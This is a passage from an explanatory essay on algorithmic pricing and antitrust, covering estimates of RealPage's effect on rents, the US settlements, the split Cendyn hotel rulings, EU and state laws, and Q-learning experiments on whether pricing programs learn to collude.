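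The council worked backwards from actual rents, as its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains. It took its elasticities, 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for the whole market, from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. In a metropolitan area where the average rent is $1,750 and a fifth of apartments use one program, a straight line between those two figures gives the group an elasticity of about 4.22. By the formula above, a group that charges $1,750 must have a cost of about $1,335 per apartment, and a building with that cost would charge about $1,687 if it priced independently. The difference of $63 is the estimated cost of coordination.

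The same calculation gives $106 with the newer elasticities, 3.26 and 1.30. Calder-Wang and Kim get only $25 with those elasticities, so the $106 doesn't mean that the true figure is higher. They model how many tenants each building would lose to each of the others, whereas the council's straight line is a rough approximation. The council also had only one average rent for each metropolitan area, so it could not tell what RealPage's clients charged.

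| Estimate | Year | Extra rent per month | Total per year | Who is assumed to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim | 2019 | $25 | $1.26 billion | Users of each program separately |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, higher figure | 2019 | $53 | $2.7 billion | All RealPage clients together |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 2023 | $70 | $3.8 billion | Users of each program separately |

The council called its total a lower bound, because other landlords can also charge more when RealPage's clients raise their rents. But this holds only if the clients maximise their joint profit. If they coordinate partly or not at all, the estimate is too high. The council also concedes in the appendix that the cost should not be attributed to the software if landlords would have coordinated without it. RealPage told Axios that it was disappointed that the council had never contacted it (*Pricing software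 adds billions to rental costs, White House says*, 2024).

### Reasons to expect a small effect

RealPage's clients may control too little of the market to raise rents much, though they have a much larger share of some parts of it than others. Only about one rental home in ten uses the software, and Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that 79% of tenants who leave an apartment building in their data move to a rental home outside the data. But the software covers about 30% of apartments in buildings with 20 or more units, and across districts of the ten cities, the share of users ranged from 2.8% at the 5th percentile to 69% at the 95th. The usual index of market concentration runs up to 10,000, and the Justice Department regards anything over 1,800 as highly concentrated. Based on who owns the apartments, the index was below 80 in all ten cities, but it approaches 3,000 in Seattle if all the buildings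 on one program count as a single owner.

The Apartment Association of Metro Denver argues in *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing* that overpricing is expensive because landlords can't recover the rent they lose while an apartment is empty. This is a good reason for a landlord not to overprice alone, but it is less convincing if neighbouring buildings raise their rents too, because then fewer tenants leave. Calder-Wang and Kim did find that users had more vacancies where the software was common.

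Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, have a better argument based on vacancies. In February 2026, the average US apartment building was 94.3% full. Nearly full buildings cannot take many tenants from a neighbouring landlord who raises the rent, so that landlord can already charge almost as much alone as in a cartel. They think this explains why the estimated rise in rents, about 1.5% in an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, is far below the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. Their conclusion comes from a computer model and concerns the size of the effect, not whether landlords coordinated. Two of the four researchers have worked as consultants on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

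Their model also points to a weakness in Calder-Wang and Kim's test. A landlord who lets an apartment today gives up the chance to let it for more next month, so an empty apartment has some value. Calder-Wang and Kim use a static model, which ignores this value, because they think it matters less for long leases than for hotel rooms or airline seats. But if waiting is worth most where the software is common, the test could wrongly indicate coordination when landlords are each just waiting for a higher rent.

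Better-run buildings may also be more likely to adopt the software. All of the 20 largest management companies used it by 2019, and users' buildings tended to be newer and taller, with more luxury amenities. Such buildings might have raised their rents faster without it. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore followed the same buildings over time, and found no sign that users' rents had begun to diverge from other buildings' rents before adoption. They also looked at adoption that was unlikely to have a local cause. For example, a company that manages buildings in Dallas and Seattle is more likely to adopt the software in Dallas if it is common in Seattle, whatever is happening to rents in Dallas. With this method, they found a similar pattern of lower rents in the recession and higher rents in the recovery.

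These checks support the findings about the software's response to demand more than the evidence of coordination, which depends mainly on the assumptions about costs. RealPage's purchase of LRO might have provided a cleaner test, because if the software coordinated its users, rents should have risen most where the two programs had previously split the market. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the following year. This could mean that the software did not coordinate anyone, but they favor the explanation that RealPage had not yet combined the programs. RealPage has said that neither program had access to the other's database.

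Even if shared data raised rents, landlords may not have colluded. In a preliminary paper, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that pooling data can change prices even when every landlord acts independently. They propose a model to separate the effects of data sharing from those of collusion. Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, before RealPage introduced AIRM. The software probably raised rents by a few percent in places where many landlords used the same program, but the evidence that it did so by coordinating them is only suggestive.

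### The settlements

The Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with RealPage on November 24, 2025. The settlement is a consent decree, an agreement that becomes a binding order once a court approves it. It mainly restricts which data RealPage may use, and the rules are stricter for recommending rents than for training the software.

When the software runs, RealPage may not use competitors' nonpublic data to recommend a rent. The law firm Reed Smith writes in *Algorithmic pricing under pressure* that the ban also covers aggregated and anonymised data. A narrow, temporary exception lets RealPage use data from outside a building's market if the building has too little history of its own and its owner has no similar building to use instead.

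RealPage may still train its models on competitors' nonpublic data, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The Justice Department (2025) told the court that the rules also limit geographic detail. Three existing models, AI Demand, AI Supply I and AI Supply II, may not use a geographic variable narrower than a state, and any future model trained on nonpublic data may not use one narrower than the whole country. So if the $1,600 apartment is in Dallas, the program may use old leases to estimate how renters in Texas react to a higher rent, but it may not use competitors' records showing that the building across the street filled up last week.

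RealPage must also redesign the features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' rents. Users must set the conditions for auto-accept themselves, and limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. According to the Justice Department, RealPage must also stop surveying the market for competitively sensitive information and stop discussing pricing strategies, or market trends based on nonpublic data, at meetings about the software. It must accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the government's case against the landlords.

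Critics disagree about whether these terms are too weak or too strict. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked in its *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules, and why the software may still use some data that competing owners enter while it runs. The first question matters because a program could, in principle, maximise its clients' joint profit using an elasticity learned from old statewide data. Doane and colleagues object that the decree removes data that could make landlords compete harder. A landlord that knows a rival has many empty apartments may cut its own rent to win tenants, and the rival then has to respond. This resembles Sugaya and Wolitzky's point that information can help a cartel's members undercut one another.

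The court must review a consent decree after a public comment period. Accounts differ on whether it gave RealPage's settlement final or only preliminary approval in a May 2026 order. The court had already entered at least one final judgment in the case on March 2, 2026.

The landlords settled separately. Cortland settled when the government added it to the case in January 2025. A proposed decree filed on August 8, 2025 bars Greystar, the largest US apartment manager with about 950,000 units, from using pricing software that relies on competitors' sensitive data and from sharing such data itself. LivCor settled in December 2025. The Justice Department (2026) filed a proposed decree with Willow Bridge on July 6, 2026. It bars the company from using other firms' nonpublic data in any pricing software of its own, even for training. That is stricter than the rule for RealPage, which may train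 its software on old data.

Renters had begun suing RealPage and its clients in 2022, and a federal court in Tennessee took over the consolidated cases. The renters' settlements total about $360 million. According to Doane and colleagues, the court had preliminarily approved 26 of them by early 2026. RealPage paid no fine in the federal case and admitted no wrongdoing, and no judge found that it had broken the Sherman Act. The federal settlement did not end the lawsuits by state attorneys general, some of which were still under way in February 2026. New York has banned algorithmic pricing in rental housing, and RealPage is challenging the ban on constitutional grounds.

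## When does using the same software count as an agreement?

RealPage settled before any court decided whether its clients had agreed to anything. Two federal appeals courts have ruled on shared pricing software, and they reached opposite outcomes in suits over the same hotel programs. Rainmaker, which Cendyn bought in 2019, developed the programs, and casino-hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City used them to price their rooms. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, upheld the dismissal of a suit by guests of the Las Vegas hotels. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived a similar suit by guests in Atlantic City.

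Both courts were reviewing a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks only whether they make a violation plausible. Nobody has yet proved in court how the software works, so much depended on what each group of guests alleged.

The main program, GuestRev, receives a hotel's prices and occupancy continuously and recommends room rates at least once a day. A hotel can set it to "autopilot", which sends the rates straight to the hotel's booking system. A companion program, RevCaster, collected competitors' public prices.

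### What the Las Vegas guests gave up

The Las Vegas guests began with two claims. The first was that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's software and follow its prices, which would be a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The second was that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, had pushed up room rates. The trial judge dismissed the first claim, and the guests abandoned their appeal on it. Only the second claim remained, so the Ninth Circuit had to assume that each hotel had chosen the software independently.

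Judge Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, held that the hotels' licences for Cendyn's software did not restrain competition between them. Each licence required Cendyn to supply software and the hotel to pay for it, but the hotel could still set its own room rates and use other programs. He compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels hire the same firm and learn that guests like to sleep late, they may all start selling a late check-out while still competing for guests. He thought the plaintiffs' proposed rule would make a hotel defend its room rates in court because it had hired a painter for its dining room.

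The guests cited a 1960 case in which the same court had upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association over a non-binding price list. Judge Bea replied that the dealers had agreed to use the list as a starting point, and that the case before him involved no such agreement. He wrote that his analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among them, and he did not decide whether a hotel restrains trade when it gives a third party binding control of its prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on April 20, 2026.

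### Five disputed facts

The suits differ most in what they allege about nonpublic data. The Las Vegas guests alleged that each hotel sent Cendyn its confidential prices and occupancy, but not that Cendyn used one hotel's figures to advise another. The Atlantic City guests did allege this, claiming that the program analysed each hotel's current data together with its competitors', and that every hotel knew this and knew that the others knew.

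The trial judge in New Jersey had found no allegation that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. The Third Circuit found several in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). The court reasoned that requiring more detail would force the guests to explain secret software before they could demand any documents about it. The hotels apparently received only recommended rates, not one another's figures, but the court thought it enough that each benefited from its rivals' data. Caesars is a defendant in both the Las Vegas and Atlantic City cases, so either the Las Vegas guests left out something important, the Atlantic City guests are wrong, or Cendyn ran its software differently in the two cities.

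There is also disagreement about how strongly pooled data points to an agreement. The Third Circuit thought that firms rarely have a legitimate reason to give competitors the benefit of their sensitive data. But Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, had already argued in January that a hotel has an obvious reason to share its data with such a company. It gets better prices in return, and would get them even if no rival signed up. He also thinks it unrealistic that a hotel could work out its rivals' data from the rates the program recommends. His argument explains well why a hotel would join independently, but it explains less well why a hotel would keep following recommendations that leave its rooms empty.

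The second disputed fact is timing. The Atlantic City hotels started using Rainmaker products between 2004 and 2018, and the trial judge did not regard decisions spread over 14 years as parallel conduct. The guests relied on what the hotels did from mid-2018, when all of them were using the program and their prices rose together. The Third Circuit answered the trial judge by pointing out that the guests had not claimed that the conspiracy began when the hotels adopted the software. It added that a program that learns from data might become a means of collusion only after enough competitors had joined. In Las Vegas, where hotels adopted the software between 2004 and about 2014, the dates made no difference because Judge Bea held that a hotel could lawfully choose software that it knew its rivals used.

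When competitors adopt software at different times, simultaneous action can't be used as evidence that they agreed to adopt it. The film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* all changed their terms for the same season, but a hotel that signed up in 2004 can't have been relying on a promise from one that signed up in 2018. If the Atlantic City hotels had an agreement, it was probably one they reached after signing up, about how to use the software.

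Hotels in both cities could override a recommended rate. Judge Bea took this to show that the licence left them free to compete, although he noted that the ability to override would be no defence for hotels that had agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations. The Third Circuit relied on the same principle, that competitors who agree on prices are fixing them even if they sometimes depart from what they agreed. The Atlantic City guests also alleged that Cendyn discouraged overrides by reserving them for "need and extreme circumstances" and scoring each hotel on how often it used them.

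Both groups of guests cited Cendyn's claim that hotels accept 90% of its recommendations. Judge Bea thought a hotel might do so because it trusted the software or found it convenient. The Third Circuit thought the figure supported an inference of agreement, and that the guests' claim might well fail if the hotels had routinely charged other prices. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that backed the defendants, argued that the hotels' decisions to override the software contradicted any agreement on prices. A hotel with a good forecaster and a hotel in a cartel would both take most of the advice, so the figure can't settle the matter. It would help more to know which recommendations the hotels rejected, because if they mostly overrode the program to charge less on slow nights, they were still competing.

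The last fact is how prices moved. According to the Atlantic City guests, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022, the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The Third Circuit found this especially suspicious in casino-hotels, which have an extra reason to fill their rooms.

Suppose a hotel can rent 80 rooms at $120 or 95 rooms at $100. Ignoring cleaning costs, it earns $9,600 at the higher rate and $9,500 at the lower one, so a hotel without a casino would charge $120. If each occupied room also brings in $60 in casino profit, the totals become $14,400 and $15,200, and the hotel should cut its rate. The court said it could think of no explanation other than collusion for casino hotels that didn't.

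There are other explanations. The 15 extra guests who come only for a cheap room may gamble very little. If each is worth $5 to the casino instead of $60, the hotel makes $14,375 at $100 and does better to keep its rate at $120, whatever its rivals do. Good software might have detected this. Also, one of the defendants, Hard Rock, opened in 2018. If the totals include it, the new hotel would have raised the group's revenue and perhaps drawn guests from the others. The Las Vegas guests had similarly complained that their hotels stopped trying to fill rooms and began to maximise profit, and Judge Bea saw nothing anticompetitive in that.

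The Atlantic City guests also had evidence of a more traditional kind. A Cendyn vice president had publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce, and the guests alleged that Cendyn led discussions with hotel managers about avoiding price wars. If they can prove this, it may be stronger evidence than the acceptance rate, because such discussions resemble the messages that the hubs passed on in the older cases.

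### A split between the courts, or one rule?

Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit as breaking from the Ninth, and *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential conflict that could lead to Supreme Court review. But Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a claim of an agreement among competitors can survive if the plaintiffs allege that the competitors gave the software company sensitive nonpublic data and that it pooled the data to recommend prices. Otherwise, a court will dismiss the claim.

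The second reading fits what the courts decided. The Ninth Circuit ruled on licences that it assumed the hotels had signed independently, with no pooling alleged. The Third Circuit ruled on an alleged agreement among the hotels, with pooling. Each court could have decided the other's case as that court did.

The Third Circuit conflicts more clearly with the trial judge in Las Vegas, who did rule on the hub-and-spoke claim. She held in 2024 that if Cendyn used data from all its customers for research, this suggested only that it was improving its product, not that one customer had access to another's secrets. The Third Circuit treats a recommendation based on rivals' current data as a kind of exchange, even if no hotel sees the data. The Ninth Circuit has not had to choose between these views because the guests dropped their appeal on this point.

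The two courts also differ in how suspicious they are of shared advice. Judge Bea started with the example of an ordinary firm that hires the same consultant as its competitors. The Third Circuit borrowed a comparison from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, who asked whether a man named Bob could collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge. If Bob may not do it, she thought, an algorithm probably may not either. The guests still have to prove their case. As Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) points out, the Third Circuit did not find Cendyn's tools unlawful or decide how they worked.

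### An economic test for agreement

Harrington's test would give a court evidence that depends less on how the plaintiffs describe the software. The test builds on his argument about fees, which is that a developer has reason to raise prices generally only if its clients have agreed to sign up together.

Harrington models a market with many similar firms. Each sells a − bp + dP units, where p is its own price, P is the average price of its rivals, and a rises and falls with demand. Only the software can adjust prices to each change in a. Let μ be the average of a, c the cost per unit, and θ the share of firms that use the software. If firms sign up independently, the average price is

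(μ + bc) / (2b − d)

for users and non-users alike. The formula does not contain θ, so the average stays the same however many firms join.

If the users have an agreement, the developer takes account of the customers they would otherwise win from one another. The users' average price, p_U, and the non-users' price, p_N, are then

p_U = [μ + (b − dθ)c + d(1 − θ)p_N] / [2(b − dθ)]

p_N = [μ + bc + dθp_U] / [2b − d(1 − θ)].

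Suppose b is 1, d is 0.5, a averages 100, and a room costs $20 to service. Solving the two equations for different values of θ gives these room rates.

| Share of hotels using the software | Average rate if they sign up independently | Users' average rate under an agreement | Non-users' rate under an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $80 | $84 | $80 |
| 50% | $80 | $90 | $81 |
| 75% | $80 | $98 | $84 |
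| 100% | $80 | $110 | – |

An economist could therefore look for an agreement by checking whether users' average price rises as more firms adopt the software. Harrington prefers this to checking whether users charge more than non-users, because the two groups may have different costs. A sharp price response to demand doesn't show whether firms have agreed. When every hotel uses the software, a rise of 10 in the demand parameter *a* raises the recommended rate by $10 with or without an agreement.

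Economists have already run the test on petrol stations in Germany, using public data, and found that users' prices were higher where more stations had adopted the software. Calder-Wang and Kim's finding that RealPage's clients charged more in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program follows the same pattern. Harrington suggests that plaintiffs could put such evidence in a complaint, where it might be enough to survive a motion to dismiss. (He discloses that, after starting this research, he worked for a defendant in litigation over hotels' use of a data analytics company.)

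The test would be hard to run in Atlantic City. All the defendants were using the software by June 2018, so the adoption rate hardly changed during the period covered by the suit. An economist would have to use earlier years, when the hotels joined one at a time, and allow for the long slump after 2008. Adoption varied more in Las Vegas, where hotels joined over about a decade, but the recession fell in the middle of that period. If the last hotels joined during a boom, room rates would have risen with adoption even without an agreement. Harrington's result also assumes a market of many small firms. He expects it to hold with fewer, but he has not proved it for a market like Atlantic City, where the suit names a handful of hotels.

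A more basic difficulty is that the test detects only agreements to adopt software. On the Third Circuit's account, the Atlantic City hotels may have adopted it separately over 14 years and only later agreed to follow its recommendations. Their room rates would then have jumped with no change in adoption, and the test would miss the agreement. Harrington acknowledges that the test works only if the number of firms in the agreement grows with the number using the software.

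A court with access to the program could instead have an expert audit it. The expert would feed it the same demand data at different adoption rates and see whether it recommended higher prices when more competitors used it. The parties' contracts may be easier to interpret. If a developer promised to supply its software only once enough competitors had signed up, Harrington would treat that as an invitation to collude, and a competitor's signature as acceptance. A fee that fell as more competitors joined could have a similar effect and look less suspicious.

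### Where the law asks for less

As well as agreements, EU law forbids "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, without reaching an agreement. The leading case on shared software is *Eturas*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in 2016. Travel agencies in Lithuania sold trips through a common booking system, and the company that ran it sent them a message announcing a cap on their online discounts. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but they had to take extra steps to do so.

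The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part, unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the cap to the authorities, or offered other evidence to rebut the presumption, such as a record of regularly exceeding the cap. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. Silence therefore counts for more than it usually does in the United States, where it would be one piece of circumstantial evidence. The reasoning resembles Justice Stone's in *Interstate Circuit*, that a firm can join a scheme by knowingly going along with it.

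Harrington thinks a firm that buys a collusive pricing program is more culpable than the travel agencies, because it chose and paid for the program, while the agencies had the cap imposed on them. But this assumes the firm knew the program would reduce competition, which the Atlantic City hotels dispute. EU law leaves firms free to react independently to one another's public prices. The European Commission recognised in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors that rivals can exchange sensitive information through the provider of a shared pricing tool. The UK competition authority opened an investigation into hotel data in February 2026.

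Some US states have changed the rules by statute. California's law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers every industry. It forbids using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which still requires an agreement. It also forbids coercing someone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price, even without an agreement. Cases are now easier to bring in California's courts because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

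New York's law has applied since December 15, 2025, but only to rental housing. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents with software that combines several landlords' data are treated as having made an unlawful agreement, so a tenant need not prove a separate understanding among them. Since January 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred landlords from setting rents with software that analyses competitors' nonpublic data, and its rule requires no proof of agreement.

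### High prices without pooled data

Suppose every hotel in a town licenses a program that reads only public room rates. The program matches any rival's price cut immediately and follows any increase within the hour. A hotel therefore gains no customers by cutting its rate and loses business for an hour at most by raising it. Rates could climb well above the competitive level, although no hotel has disclosed or agreed to anything. The licences are lawful under *Gibson*. A plaintiff would get little help from the reasoning in *Cornish-Adebiyi*, because the court relied heavily on the exchange of nonpublic data. California's statute would apply only if someone conspired or coerced.

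*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) presents a model in which prices rise when firms use the same algorithm. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that courts should treat some tacit collusion by algorithm as unlawful, and that an agreement can exist without nonpublic data or shared intent. According to Sethi, the law tolerates tacit collusion only because parallel prices are ambiguous evidence and the possible remedies would do more harm than good.

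Sethi argues that software weakens both reasons because a court can examine the rules a program follows. In the hotel example, a judge could order the developer to remove the rule about following increases and leave each hotel to set its own rates. This is a good answer to Judge Breyer's worry about writing a workable order, but it is less convincing about proof, because competitive sellers match price cuts too, and a program that has learned its behaviour from data may contain no rule that anyone can identify.

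The developer may also be the only one at fault. Harrington lists harm that a software company causes without its clients' request, approval or knowledge as a separate danger from a cartel. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, he argues that such a company may have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices on its own, and he finds existing law inadequate. This incentive is also a problem for his own test, which assumes that a developer selling to independent firms would not change the average price. If that assumption is wrong, prices could rise with adoption even if no client had agreed to anything, and a court that relied on the test would wrongly find a conspiracy.

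## Do learning algorithms reach high prices without agreeing?

The hotel program that matched every price cut followed a rule its developer had written, but a program can also learn its own pricing rule by trial and error. If rival sellers' programs each learn to charge high prices this way, there may be no agreement for a court to find and no intermediary. Economists raised this possibility between 2018 and 2021 with experiments on a simple method called Q-learning. Later studies have reproduced the high prices but cast doubt on the original explanation for them.

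### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell, Q(s, a), holds an estimate of the profit, now and in future, from taking action a in situation s. The estimates start as rough guesses. After each action the program records its profit π and the new situation s′, and corrects the cell it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ × (highest value in row s′)].

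The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on new information, and δ is the discount factor.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment. Two sellers each pay $1 to supply a unit, and their products differ slightly, so the higher-priced seller keeps some customers. (The model has no currency or fixed number of customers. This example uses dollars and 1,000 potential customers to make it easier to follow.) If the sellers compete independently, each charges about $1.47 and earns $223 a period. If both charge the monopoly price of about $1.93, each earns $337. If one seller charges $1.66 while its rival stays at $1.93, that seller earns about $414 and the rival earns $197.

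Part of one seller's table might look like this, with invented values.

| Last period's prices (own, rival's) | Value of charging $1.66 | Value of charging $1.93 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.93, $1.93 | $6,400 | $6,350 |
| $1.66, $1.93 | $5,800 | $5,500 |

Suppose both sellers charged $1.93 last period. The program rates a cut to $1.66 slightly higher than staying put, so it cuts its price and earns $414. That moves it to the second row, where the best value is only $5,800, because in the past the rival has usually cut its own price next. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the new value of the cell is

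0.85 × $6,400 + 0.15 × ($414 + 0.95 × $5,800) ≈ $6,329.

This is less than $6,350, so the next time both sellers charge $1.93, the program will keep its price at $1.93. It does so only because the number in one cell is now lower, without any model of what its rival is doing.

The program sometimes picks a price at random, because if it always chose the price with the highest number, it would never discover that a neglected price was better. In this experiment, the probability of a random choice in period t is e^(−βt), which starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero at a speed set by β.

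### The forced price cut

The two programs set their prices simultaneously, choosing from 15 prices between just below the competitive level and just above the monopoly level. Each program's memory held only the last period's two prices, which gave it 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 cells. The programs could not send each other messages, and nobody had instructed them to collude. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 sessions for each. They treated learning as complete when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions met this criterion, taking from 400,000 to several million periods. With α and β in the middle of their ranges, the average was 850,000 periods.

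By then the programs were earning 70% to 90% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, depending on α and β. In the sessions the researchers studied most closely, the average was 85%, or about $320 a period in the example. The average fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

The researchers tested whether the high prices came from a strategy or simply from poor learning. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, which gave future profit little weight, the programs obtained only 16% of the extra profit. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish a rival for its last price, also gained little.

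The researchers then took two programs that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. If both had been charging $1.78, for example, the other program dropped to about $1.54, which is still above the competitive price. In more than 95% of cases, the first program lost more from the forced cut than it gained. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. They never saw the grim trigger, in which a price cut is punished permanently, and they think this is because a random price from experimentation would sooner or later have set it off.

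*Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) found similar results when sellers take turns setting prices. Klein considers this more realistic because competing programs are unlikely to change their prices at exactly the same moment. His sellers offer identical goods, so the cheaper one takes the whole market, and each program bases its price only on its rival's current price. Because each price stays in force while the rival sets its own, each update of the table counts two periods of profit instead of one.

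When the programs had only a few prices to choose from, they often settled on a single high price, and neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. With more prices available, they increasingly fell into cycles. For example, two cement sellers might undercut each other from $60 down to $30 in small steps until one of them jumped back to $60. Average prices stayed above the competitive level, but at least one program could usually have earned more with a different strategy. *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* extends Klein's model to uncertain market conditions. Profits remain above the competitive level, but with enough uncertainty, price wars are the only pattern left.

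### Can programs learn this in a real market?

A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 97 years to get through 850,000 periods, and one that changed them every minute would need about 19 months. The programs also charge random prices for much of that time, which would cost a real firm money. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) calls this experimentation a kind of "costless pre-game". Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that the experiments give no immediate reason for alarm, partly because learning is so slow. The discount factor strengthens their objection. At 0.95 per period, profit 100 periods away has a weight of only 0.6%, so a firm that valued the future this way would not invest in a strategy that pays off after several hundred thousand periods.

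Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms can first train their programs on a computer in seconds. But this training transfers poorly. When the researchers paired programs from different sessions, the share of the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%. The new pairs then learned to coordinate again, with somewhat lower profits, in less than a tenth of the original time, but this still took tens of thousands of periods. At one price a minute, 40,000 periods is about four weeks. Slow learning therefore rules out this kind of coordination for a shop that reprices daily, but perhaps not for an online seller.

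The results also depend on how the program learns. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had each program also work out what the prices it did not charge would have earned, and update its estimates for those prices. Prices then fell to the competitive level. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), enough random experimentation also eliminates collusion among Q-learning programs, and there is no evidence that firms use Q-learning widely. Klein likewise thought it unlikely that any real pricing program relied entirely on Q-learning. Dorner adds that simple simulated markets let researchers use simple programs and avoid many of the problems that engineers face in real markets.

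Other learning methods usually end up competing, at least when the sellers' products are identical. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard methods with one another and with themselves. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had settled near the competitive price. The clearest exception was a method called UCB, which favours whichever price might still turn out to be the best. Two UCB programs stayed close to the highest price allowed. Klein describes earlier work that suggests a reason: such programs can end up experimenting in step, so neither discovers that it would gain by undercutting the other. (In the same market, some pricing agents built on language models also kept prices high.)

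Calvano and colleagues found high prices at every combination of α and β they tested, and also when one seller had lower costs or demand varied at random. When they increased the number of available prices from 15 to 100, the programs still obtained 70% of the extra profit. A more recent experiment with 100 prices, in which training stopped after two million periods, produced an average price that corresponds to a little over a third of that profit. The high prices therefore seem to be a real property of these programs rather than the result of one lucky choice of settings, but how high they are depends on choices that a firm's engineers would make for other reasons.

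### Punishment or failed learning?

Economists call algorithmic collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious if the programs have failed to find a profitable price cut. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) uses this distinction and proves, for any number of sellers, that Q-learning programs can lock in high prices once they stop experimenting. It also gives a lower bound on the probability that this happens.

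The forced price cut was meant to show that the collusion was genuine. Den Boer and colleagues object that strategies without punishment can produce the same fall and recovery. If two programs' tables happen to lead back to $1.78 from every other pair of prices, usually through lower prices, a disturbance will tend to look like a short price war followed by a reconciliation.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this on 1,024 pairs of trained programs. They switched off learning and first repeated the original experiment, with the same result. The forced price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as if the first program had cheated. Epivent and Lambin had already seen this response in the same simulated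 market. It does not rule out a punishment rule, because such a rule can treat any price change as a breach, but a cartel member would have little reason to punish a rival for charging more.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also traced where each pair of programs went from all 225 possible situations. In 914 pairs, all 225 led back to the same prices or the same cycle, so the recovery after a price cut would have followed any other disturbance too. They then matched the programs with an opponent that used the grim trigger and started at a cooperative price. If the programs had learned to avoid punishment, they should not have undercut this opponent, but 77% did so within four periods, which brought on permanently low prices.

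Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's most important test was whether a program could profit by cheating. Calvano and colleagues had forced a program to cheat once and then return to its usual behaviour, which is a poor way to cheat. Suppose two sellers earn $100 a week each. If one cuts its price for a single week, it might earn $120, then $70 and $90 while prices recover, and end up $20 worse off. If it instead keeps its price just below its rival's throughout the recovery, it might earn $110 every week from then on. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best such plan for each program against its partner's fixed strategy, and found that it would raise discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only one pair in 1,024 had no profitable way to cheat. They think prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they learn that cheating is profitable.

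Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their main sessions, each program was already doing the best it could against the other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two findings are compatible, because they read the earlier test as checking only one price change at a time. They also trained five pairs of programs for as long as the original experiment required. The average gain from the best plan was 10.4%, though five pairs are too few to give a precise figure.

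The original paper offers some evidence for real punishment. When the researchers forced a small price cut, both programs then dropped their prices below it, which is hard to explain if prices just drift back to where they were. Programs whose rivals responded more harshly to cuts also tended to earn more. A competitor would need to know its rival's entire table to work out the best way to cheat, so in practice the high prices might be safer than the 17.5% figure suggests.

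For Q-learning in this simulated market, the later tests suggest that high prices are more likely to come from a learned habit than from a system of threats that looks deliberate. Buyers pay the same either way, but the difference matters to a regulator that wants to lower prices. If the habit exists only between two particular programs, replacing one of them will break it, at least for a while. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had not trained together, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

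### German petrol stations

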